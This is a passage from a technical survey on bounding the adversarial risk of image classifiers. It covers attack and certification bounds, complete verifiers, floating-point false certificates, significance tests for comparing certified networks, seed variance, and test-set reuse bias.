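The interval for the MTL-IBP network is 20.6 points wide, with 18.7 points due to undecided images and 1.9 to sampling error. Four times as many test images would reduce the width only to about 19.6 points, and no number of images would bring it below 18.7 without a better attack or certifier. Using fewer images would make more sense. With 2,500 images, the sampling margins would double, adding 1.9 points to the width, but the certifier could spend four times as long on each image. The interval would become narrower overall if the extra time settled more than about 2% of the images.

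For the CIFAR-10 network of Tjeng and colleagues, the gap is only 0.36 points, while the sampling margins add up to about 2 points. Testing more images would shorten the interval, but even a perfect certifier would shorten it only slightly. The MNIST network has no undecided images, so only testing more images can shorten its interval.

When complete verification of every undecided image would take too much computation, researchers can verify a random sample of them. Suppose they randomly draw 200 of the 1,867 undecided images, settle them all, and find that 60 have adversarial examples. The estimated risk is then 31.24% plus 30% of 18.67%, or 36.8%, with a 95% margin of about 1.5 points. This replaces a 19-point gap with sampling error and takes about a ninth of the computation needed to settle every image. If the verifier cannot settle some of the sampled images, part of the gap remains,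 and dropping those images would bias the estimate.

### What a stronger certifier changes

The upper estimate of adversarial risk can depend heavily on the certifier. For the originally published MTL-IBP network, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 51.35% with fast certification and 63.24% with complete verification, which lowers the upper estimate from 48.65% to 36.76%. Complete verification certified about 1,189 more images, a change about twelve times as large as the sampling margin.

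Weaker certification can even reverse a ranking. The next table gives the results for all four networks that Kaulen and colleagues retrained at ε = 2/255. The SABR training method applies interval bounds to a small box around an adversarial example, and CROWN-IBP combines CROWN with interval bounds.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified by a fast method | Undecided |
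|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 68.76% | 50.09% | 18.67% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 64.06% | 46.29% | 17.77% |
| IBP | 67.35% | 57.50% | 53.21% | 4.29% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 57.82% | 53.97% | 3.85% |

The IBP network is about three points better than the MTL-IBP network under fast certification but eleven points worse under attack. The range for the IBP network's risk, 42.5% to 46.8%, lies inside the MTL-IBP network's range, so these figures don't show which network is more robust. Both robustness and ease of certification improve a network's result under a fast certifier, and training with pure interval bounds produces networks that are easy to certify.

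At ε = 8/255, the undecided shares are smaller, between 2.6% and 5.7%, so a stronger certifier could raise certified accuracy by less. Kaulen and colleagues also found that fast certification and complete certification ranked networks in almost the same order at this radius, but agreed less closely at 2/255, especially for MTL-IBP.

Spending more time verifying each image yields diminishing returns. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit for complete verification on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. Total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same networks still offered the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. A short limit may therefore be enough for choosing among networks, but anyone estimating a single network's risk must still count every image that timed out as a possible failure.

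### Closing the gap

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to eliminate the gap for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. They turned the search for an adversarial example into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The only obstacle in a standard network is the ReLU, y = max(x, 0). If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities and one variable a, which is either 0 or 1, describe the ReLU exactly:

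$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l(1-a).$$

With a = 1 these constraints force y = x, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. Given enough time, a solver either finds an allowed input for which some wrong class scores higher than the right one or proves that no such input exists.

The number of combinations of 0s and 1s doubles with each such variable, but many ReLUs do not need one. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative within $B_\epsilon(x)$, the ReLU is linear there. In the MNIST network with no gap, an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs needed a variable per image, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. A network with the same architecture, but trained against attacks, needed 546 variables and 136 seconds. The solver could only narrow that network's adversarial error to between 4.21% and 7.21%, because some images reached the time limit of 1,200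 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues also determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within $B_\epsilon(x)$ for networks trained at larger values of ε. These exact results show how far the attack's lower bound and the certificate's upper bound were from the true adversarial error on the test set. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss and returns it to $B_\epsilon(x)$ whenever it leaves.

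| ε (MNIST) | Error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Upper bound from earlier certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The exact error was closer to the attack's figure than to the certificate's in all four cases. It lay about 16% of the way up the range between them at ε = 0.1 and 42% of the way at ε = 0.4, where PGD missed adversarial examples for almost a tenth of the test set. Accuracy under PGD would have been a reasonable estimate of true robust accuracy for the first network but much too high for the last.

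Combining certifiers can also lower the upper bound. On another MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues bounded the adversarial error between 14.36% and 30.81%. An older certifier had proved robustness for 372 of the images on which their solver timed out. If both certifiers are sound, a proof from either is enough, so the upper bound drops to 27.09%.

Today's leading complete verifiers combine fast bounds with branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole of $B_\epsilon(x)$. If these don't determine whether the image is robust, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an adversarial example. α,β-CROWN, which uses this method on GPUs, won the 2025 verification competition described by Kaulen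 and colleagues, and again in 2026.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of what such a verifier can do with a full test set. For a new set of competition problems, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each of six MTL-IBP networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below assumes that α,β-CROWN found a counterexample or an ordinary misclassification for every image that it neither certified nor timed out on.

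| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 27.4–34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 25.4–39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 63.2–64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 64.1–65.4% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255, standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 69.8–72.2% |
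| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 67.6–71.7% |

For the two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is smaller than the combined sampling margins of about 1.9 points, so a larger test set would help more than a better verifier. At ε = 2/255, the verifier is still the limiting factor. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but its true robust accuracy could be higher.

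Ladner and colleagues selected 60 images from these runs for the competition, ten per network, and deliberately included hard ones. Eighteen had already timed out at 1,000 seconds. With an average of six minutes per image, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 33.

Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. That percentage does not carry over to an ordinary test set, because the problems involve aircraft controllers and power grids as well as images, and their designers often removed the easy cases. Size alone no longer prevents verification, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel.

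### When an end of the range is wrong

A weak attack or certifier makes the range wider than necessary, but the range still contains the true error. A false certificate is more serious, because it can push the upper end below the true error. If at most a share φ of fresh inputs receive false certificates, then

$$R_{\text{adv}} \le R_{\text{cert}} + \varphi.$$

With randomized smoothing, the chosen error rate α limits the part of φ that comes from sampling noise, but the parts that come from rounding errors and software bugs have no preset limit.

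In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that rounding alone can produce false certificates. They attacked MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. They darkened a certified image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the allowed perturbation with the smallest margin between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong one. This margin was so small that, after random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels, accumulated rounding error could make the network misclassify the image, even though the verifier had certified that no such mistake existed. Different ways of computing the same network produce different rounding errors, so each needed its own adversarial image.

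The method steers an image towards the edge of what the verifier can prove. Few ordinary test images should fall so close to that edge by chance, so this kind of error probably changes a reported certified accuracy very little. It matters much more if an attacker can choose the original image. Jia and Rinard also considered attackers who supply the network, and built networks for which CROWN gave wrong results.

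One remedy is to verify the computer code instead of an idealised network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show how the two can differ in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases on the real numbers, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and a slightly smaller value at x = 15.000003. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one definite verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so they cannot yet replace specialised verifiers. More practical options are to round every bound outwards, which some verifiers already do, or to use networks that compute with integers.

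Rounding affects randomized smoothing too. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed an example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point that has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. They used the same weakness to obtain false certificates on CIFAR-10. They also devised a version of smoothing that stays valid in computer arithmetic and is about as fast as the standard one for inputs with a limited set of pixel values. For the image classifiers they tried, its certificates were very similar to the standard ones, so published certified accuracies for such classifiers are probably close to correct, even where the proofs behind them don't account for rounding.

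Rounding can also invalidate the lower end if it makes a failed attack appear successful. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a tiny amount, so one tool could receive credit for a proof and another for a counterexample to the same statement. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the network's output meets the condition only to within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. The same standard suits a risk estimate, so A should include an image only if the perturbed input lies within $B_\epsilon(x)$ and the network, run as it will run in use, misclassifies it.

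Ordinary bugs in the verification tools are a further risk. Ladner and colleagues list wrong results, or missing or invalid counterexamples, for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one such error, on a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, a new tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, had 955.

A verifier's proofs may also go unrefuted only because the test problems could not expose an error. On 200 verification problems for vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while the next best tool reported 123. No other tool refuted any of ACT's proofs, but the designers of the problems had removed most images with adversarial examples and warned that the problems might not reveal unsound verifiers.

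If a reliable, independent method rechecks 300 randomly chosen certificates and finds no false ones, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of the certificates are false. For a network with a certified accuracy of 50%, that would raise the upper bound on adversarial risk by at most half a percentage point. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

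### Both ends must come from the same network

Pairing the best accuracy under attack with the best certified accuracy from a leaderboard or results table can give impossible bounds, because the two figures may come from different networks. At ε = 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 64.54% for an MTL-IBP network and an accuracy under attack of 57.50% for an IBP network. Combining these figures would make the adversarial error at least 42.50% and at most 35.46%.

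Most mismatched pairs look more plausible. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024. Certified accuracies at the same ε are far lower. Bohang Zhang and colleagues reached about 40% in 2022 with a network built from $\ell_\infty$ distances, and the best of the 2026 networks trained with MTL-IBP reached 35.49%.

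The attack result shows only that the first network's adversarial error on the test set is at least about 26%. Without certificates for that network, the upper bound on this error is 100%. The MTL-IBP network classifies only 57.19% of unperturbed images correctly, so its robust accuracy must be well below 74%, and verification puts it between 35.49% and 36.83%. These results therefore do not show that the best achievable robust accuracy, or the robust accuracy of any one of these networks, lies between 40% and 74%.

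Two networks trained with the same settings still have different weights, so attacking the retrained MTL-IBP network does not bound the adversarial error of the published one. The published network's certified accuracy of 63.24% therefore cannot be combined with the retrained network's 68.76% accuracy under attack to narrow the gap to 5.5 points. Without attack results for the published network, the lower bound on its adversarial error is its clean error of 19.89%. Attacking the published weights directly would probably raise that bound considerably, with a small fraction of the computation that complete verification took.

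## Comparing certified models and allowing for the training seed

Papers on certified training usually test a new network and an older one on the same images and report which has the higher certified accuracy. The separate margins of error for the two scores don't reliably show whether that network is also better in the population, because both scores depend on the same images. If the test set happens to contain many easy images, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly changes.

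### Counting the inputs where two networks differ

Suppose researchers test networks A and B on the same n inputs and count each correct and certified prediction as a success. Let b be the number of inputs on which only A succeeds and c the number on which only B does. Inputs with the same result for both networks cancel out, so A's lead is (b − c)/n. Its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

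Statisticians call the b + c inputs with different results discordant. The last term is usually tiny, so the standard error is close to $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant inputs. If the two networks have the same certified accuracy in the population, each discordant input is equally likely to favour either network. Given the total b + c, the count b then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Researchers can compute the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one from the binomial distribution, or use the approximation

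$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

which is significant at the 5% level if it lies outside ±1.96.

The table shows two invented comparisons on 10,000 inputs. Network A leads by 50 inputs, or half a percentage point, in both.

| | 200 discordant inputs | 1,000 discordant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 125 | 525 |
| Only B succeeds | 75 | 475 |
| Standard error of the lead | 0.14 points | 0.32 points |
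| 95% interval for the lead | 0.2 to 0.8 points | −0.1 to 1.1 points |
| z | 3.54 | 1.58 |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 0.0005 | 0.12 |

The lead is clear with 200 discordant inputs but unclear with 1,000. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would make it look unclear in both cases. For certified accuracies near 35%, this would give the difference a standard error of 0.67 points, equivalent to assuming about 4,550 discordant inputs. That many would be expected only if one network's success on an image were unrelated to the other's, but networks tend to succeed on the same easy images.

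### SABR and MTL-IBP at ε = 8/255

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) reported a certified accuracy of 35.13% for its method, SABR, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reported 35.44% for MTL-IBP in the same setting. On the full test set these are 3,513 and 3,544 images, so MTL-IBP leads by 31 images, or 0.31 percentage points.

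Based on the two totals, the number of discordant images could be as low as 31, if the MTL-IBP network succeeded wherever the SABR network did and on 31 more images, or as high as 7,057, if the networks had no successes in common. The lead is significant only if there are at most about 235 discordant images. The published percentages therefore show neither that the MTL-IBP network has the higher certified accuracy in the population nor that the two networks are equal. A file recording whether each network succeeded on each image would be enough to run the test.

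Even a significant result might be due to the verifiers. Müller and colleagues used MN-BaB, while De Palma and colleagues used a verifier based on the OVAL framework, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. On the MTL-IBP network, this slower verification raised certified accuracy by 0.80 points, from 34.64% to 35.44%. That gain is more than twice the lead over SABR, so a modest difference between the two verifiers could have produced the lead.

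Other groups' results for the same two methods do not settle which has the higher certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned and trained both in one software library and got certified accuracies of 35.34% for SABR and 35.41% for MTL-IBP, a difference of seven images. Kaulen and colleagues retrained both with the published settings, used only a fast certifier, and got 34.47% for SABR and 32.33% for MTL-IBP.

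### One network or a training method

McNemar's test compares two particular networks with fixed weights, which is what someone choosing between two networks to download needs. A paper that proposes a training method usually makes the broader claim that networks trained this way tend to do better. Training starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so a different seed gives a different network.

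The 95% binomial interval for the published MTL-IBP network, 34.5% to 36.4%, does not include variation between training runs, because all 10,000 results come from one set of weights.

Scores on a fixed test set can vary between runs because some networks are better, or because equally good networks succeed on different images and some happen to suit this test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated these two causes for ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training 60,000 networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but the quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

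Let s² be the variance of the test-set score across runs, and let $q_i$ be the share of runs that succeed on input i. Jordan proved that

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(s^2 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)\right)$$

is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the networks' true accuracy in the population. The subtracted term is the variance that would arise if success on one image were unrelated to success on any other. In Jordan's experiment it accounted for nearly everything, and the networks' true accuracies had an estimated standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

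Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found that CIFAR-10 accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%, so the seed alone could explain a half-point difference. Jordan's results suggest that, for networks trained long enough, most of such a gap would disappear on new images. But after only four passes through the training data, the true accuracies of Jordan's networks had a standard deviation of 0.52 points.

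The formula needs only a success or failure for each input, so it also works for certified accuracy. But the result may be quite different, because two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easy they are to certify.

### Le and Cao's ten seeds

Le and Cao measured this difference directly. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten on greyscale images of Mars, classified by whether they showed frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds. Training stopped when accuracy on the test set reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars. The final accuracies had standard deviations of 0.057 percentage points for MNIST and 0.198 for Mars.

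Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They also counted the certified images in the first 50 and the last 50, and calculated the correlation between these two counts across the ten networks. The last column of the table applies Jordan's formula to their results. Since the formula needs results for each image, the column instead subtracts the largest possible correction, the binomial variance. It therefore gives a low estimate of how much the networks differ in the population.

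| Images | ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves | Low estimate for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 | 22.1 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 | 28.6 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 | 20.2 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 | 4.3 points |
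| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 | 1.4 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 | 3.4 points |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 | 3.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 | 3.3 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 | 10.8 points |

On MNIST, the best and worst networks were as much as 83 points apart. Testing on only 100 images could produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points, so nearly all of this variation reflects real differences between the networks. The high correlations also support this conclusion. Le and Cao are therefore right that Jordan's reassuring result for ordinary accuracy does not apply to these networks, and that more test images would not remove the variation.

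Small samples are enough to explain the weaker correlations on Mars, which Le and Cao take as evidence that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new images. They may still be right. With 50 images in each half, chance can move each score by up to 7 points, which easily hides real differences of 4 or 5 points. With only ten networks, the correlations are also rough estimates, and the lowest, 0.311, is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8.

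They conclude more broadly that published improvements in certified robustness are "likely unconvincing". They surveyed eleven papers from 2019 to 2026, none of which reported confidence intervals, and recorded the largest improvement in each. These ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the standard deviations of 28.9 points on MNIST and 11.8 on Mars. A chi-square test showed that the standard deviation on MNIST exceeds 9.85 points. For Mars, the test showed that it exceeds 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but did not show that it exceeds 9.85 (p = 0.17). However, the Mars test used the largest of six standard deviations. The other five were at most 6.3 points, and five of the eleven improvements were larger than 6.3.

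A more serious problem is that the survey compares different kinds of network. Nearly all the surveyed papers train or design networks to be certifiable, whereas Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does not reward certifiability. Their values of ε on MNIST are also less than a tenth of the usual 0.1, and lie where the certified share falls steeply. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share drops by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in ε. Two networks with the same curve shifted by 0.001 in ε would therefore differ by about 30 points at the same ε. The stopping rule may add variation, because some networks reach the accuracy threshold sooner than others.

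### Seeds under certified training

The seed has mattered much less in most experiments with certified training. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks from their hyperparameter search with three seeds each, and the largest standard deviation was 0.5 points. De Palma and colleagues repeated their MTL-IBP experiment at ε = 8/255 three times. Certified accuracy across the four runs ranged from 35.05% to 35.44% and averaged 35.25%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The published 35.44% was the best of the four, and the worst run was below SABR's 35.13%.

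This variation is so small that the four networks could be equally good in the population. With 10,000 images and a certified accuracy of 35%, chance differences in which images each network succeeds on could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.48 points.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) studied why training with loose interval bounds often produces higher certified accuracy than training with tighter ones. As a check, they trained two kinds of network with IBP on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, using ten seeds for each. The table shows their results, which are less reassuring, beside the others.

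| Networks | Runs | Standard deviation of certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MNIST, ε = 0.007 (Le and Cao) | 10 | 28.9 points |
| IBP, MNIST, ε = 0.3, fully connected (Jovanović and colleagues) | 10 | 2.45 points |
| IBP, MNIST, ε = 0.3, convolutional (Jovanović and colleagues) | 10 | 0.56 points |
| IBP, FashionMNIST, ε = 0.3, fully connected (Jovanović and colleagues) | 10 | 1.82 points |
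| IBP, FashionMNIST, ε = 0.3, convolutional (Jovanović and colleagues) | 10 | 0.86 points |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 (De Palma and colleagues) | 4 | about 0.2 points |
| CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, same setting (De Palma and colleagues) | 4 | 0.29 points |
| Four certified training methods (Kaulen and colleagues) | 3 | at most 0.5 points |

For both MNIST networks, the figure in the main results of Jovanović and colleagues was the best of the ten runs. They expected this because they had tuned the settings on that seed. The selection raised the fully connected network's reported certified accuracy to 74.0%, against a ten-seed mean of 70.7%. A rival method with tighter bounds reached 70.5% in a single run, so IBP's lead falls from 3.5 points to 0.2 when the mean replaces the best run. On FashionMNIST, IBP was 0.7 points behind the same rival in the main results, but its ten-seed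 mean was 0.4 points ahead. The paper's overall conclusion does not depend on these close cases, because IBP's lead over every method with tighter bounds on the convolutional MNIST network is larger than the variation between seeds.

Certified training can also be unstable. In another experiment, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened the interval bounds. The standard deviation across four seeds was 0.3 to 0.6 points with slight loosening, but reached 22.1 points in one setting with heavier loosening, probably because training failed for some seeds and worked for others. It is therefore not safe to assume a standard deviation of 0.5 points for every new method.

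None of these studies compared ordinary and certified training on the same images, so it isn't clear how much of the difference from Le and Cao's results is due to the type of training. Even so, Le and Cao's standard deviations are a poor estimate of the noise in the papers they surveyed. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and even the smallest improvement in the survey is almost three times as large. If it is 2.45 points, as for the fully connected IBP network, seven of the eleven improvements are within two standard deviations of zero. Le and Cao are right to ask papers to report their uncertainty, but their data do not show that the published improvements are mostly due to chance.

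### How many runs a comparison needs

Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, their largest standard deviation. The 0.31-point gap between SABR and MTL-IBP is not significant by this rule. But the threshold is generally too low for comparing single runs. If two equally good methods both had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their results would differ by more than 0.5 points in almost half of such comparisons. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, this would happen only about 8% of the time. The typical standard deviation is plausibly nearer 0.2, because estimates from three runs are very rough and the largest of several dozen would tend to be about twice the true value.

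Jordan's analysis also gives a rough estimate of the number of discordant images. If success on each image is independent across runs, two runs of the same method will differ on about 2n²s² images. With n = 10,000 images and a standard deviation s of 0.2 points, that is 800, though the number would be lower if some of the variation came from real differences between networks. Networks from two different methods probably differ on at least as many images. The lead of 31 images would be significant only if there were no more than about 235 discordant images, so it is probably not significant even as a comparison of the two published networks.

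To compare methods, researchers can train several networks with each and compare the means. For $k_A$ runs of method A and $k_B$ runs of method B, a slightly cautious standard error for the difference in the population is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{k_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{k_B} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}.$$

$s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations across runs. To get $s_d$, researchers subtract the share of B's runs that succeed on each image from the share of A's, then calculate the standard deviation of these differences across images. More runs reduce the first two terms, but reducing the third requires more images.

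Intervals based on very few runs are wide even when the scores look stable. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares the ordinary accuracy of two versions of an image recognition system, each trained with three seeds. The means differ by 0.100 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.622 to 0.822. With three pairs of runs, the interval must extend 4.30 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With ten pairs, it would extend 2.26 standard errors either side.

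Randomized smoothing has the same problem. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports the average certified radius over five seeds for each of five training methods. On CIFAR-10, the variation between seeds is small enough to separate the weakest methods from the strongest. The two best methods average 0.717 and 0.701, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors, which is not quite significant with five runs each. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the setting. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) estimates that reducing the standard error of mean clean accuracy to about 0.1 points would take 16 training runs at one noise level and roughly 400 at another.

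Suppose the true difference between SABR and MTL-IBP is 0.31 points and both standard deviations are 0.2 points. Eight runs of each method would then give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference on this test set. If the standard deviations were 0.5 points, about 40 runs of each would be needed. In the experiments of Kaulen and colleagues at ε = 8/255, complete verification took an average of 12 seconds per image for MTL-IBP networks and 16 for SABR networks. Verifying eight networks of each kind on all 10,000 images would therefore take about 600 hours on one of their GPUs.

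## How reusing a test set biases the estimate

If researchers certify several networks on the same test images and report the highest score, they cannot rely on the binomial interval for a single network, even if every certificate is correct and the images are a random sample.

### The best of a fixed list

Suppose researchers train k networks without looking at the test set, then certify them all on the same n images. Each score is an unbiased estimate of that network's certified accuracy in the population, but the highest score is biased upwards, because the top-scoring network tends to be one that did better on these images than it would in the population. If 300 networks all had a true certified accuracy of 35% and their successes were independent, the best score on 10,000 images would average about 36.4%. Real networks succeed on many of the same images, so their scores tend to be too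 high or too low together, and the bias is smaller. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the best of k scores exceeds the best true accuracy by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2k)/2n}$ on average, which is 1.8 percentage points for 300 networks and 10,000 images.

A margin of error for the winner follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that one network's score misses its true value by more than t is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. The chance that at least one of k scores misses by that much is at most the sum of the k separate chances, $2ke^{-2nt^2}$, which statisticians call a union bound. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

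$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 points for one network, 2.2 for 300 and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because the number of networks, k, appears only inside a logarithm. The margin holds for all k networks at once, including the one that scores best. Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrower. Near an accuracy of 35%, their margin is about 0.9 points for a single network and 1.8 for 300, if each of the 300 gets an equal share of the 5% chance of error.

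The count k must include every network the researchers might have reported, even those they never published. If the goal is only an upper bound on adversarial risk, k need not include additional sound certifiers tried on the same network.

The headline ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues are a real example of a small bias, since they report the best of three noise levels at each radius. At radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 has the highest certified accuracy of the three, at 49%. At radius 1.0, only the other two are candidates, because σ = 0.25 cannot certify beyond about 0.95. There, σ = 0.50 has 37% and σ = 1.00 has 33%. If those two had equal certified accuracy in the population but different results on a fifth of the test images, reporting the better one would add about 0.8 points on average. Any real difference between them would make the bias smaller.

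At radii 2.0 and 3.0 there is no selection, since only σ = 1.00 can certify that far. The table lists σ = 0.50 as the source of the 19% at radius 2.0, but this is probably a misprint. With 100,000 noisy copies, that noise level cannot certify beyond about 1.9, and σ = 1.00 also gives 19% at radius 2.0.

The union bound also applies to whole curves. With 500 images, a 95% band for one curve extends 6.1 points either side, and a band that covers all three curves at once extends 6.9. The wider band also covers the best-of-three curve that supplies the values in the headline table, so selection matters little here compared with sampling error.

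### When earlier scores guide the next model

Researchers seldom fix the list in advance. They certify a network, look at the score, change the loss or the training schedule, and try again. Each later network therefore depends on the test images through the earlier scores. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network chosen independently of the test images, so it doesn't apply to these later networks.

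One remedy is to take a union bound over every network the researcher could have tested. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that a score on n images can take n + 1 values, so a researcher who always reacts to the same scores in the same way could reach at most $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different networks in round k. The union bound is valid but almost useless, because for 300 rounds and 10,000 images it gives a margin of 37 points.

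Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how a large bias can arise. Suppose a test set has two classes and hidden labels, and anyone may submit a list of predicted labels and see its accuracy. The attacker needs no knowledge of the task:

1. Label all n test inputs at random, k times over, and submit each list.
2. Record the k reported accuracies.
3. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
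4. For each input, submit the label that most of the remaining lists give it.

With 10,000 inputs and 300 lists, about 150 lists survive step 3, and their average accuracy is about 50.4%. This small advantage is due to luck, but it makes each surviving list slightly more likely than not to have the right label for any given input in this test set. The vote combines these advantages and scores about 53.9%, compared with about 51.4% for the best single list. On new inputs, the vote would be right half the time.

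The bias in this attack grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas for a fixed list it is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. Only the last submission uses earlier scores, yet its score is 3.9 points too high, well outside the 2.2-point margin for a fixed list of 300.

The same trick could inflate certified accuracy. If more than half of the selected networks are certified correct at an input, so is their majority vote, because no allowed perturbation can change those networks' votes. Researchers who keep and combine the changes that raised the test score may do something similar unintentionally. The $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate is only the worst case, and how much this inflates published scores has to be measured.

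### Limiting what the scores reveal

The attack works because the exact scores contain information about the hidden labels. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that releases less of this information. Researchers can examine one data set freely, and the algorithm keeps a second one hidden. For each new network, it compares the scores on the two sets. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the score on the open set, and the researchers learn only that the hidden score is close to it. If the difference is larger, it returns the hidden score plus random noise and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The noise ensures that no single hidden image has much influence on the answers.

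To answer m questions to within τ, with probability at least 1 − β and for as long as the budget lasts, it is enough for the hidden set to have

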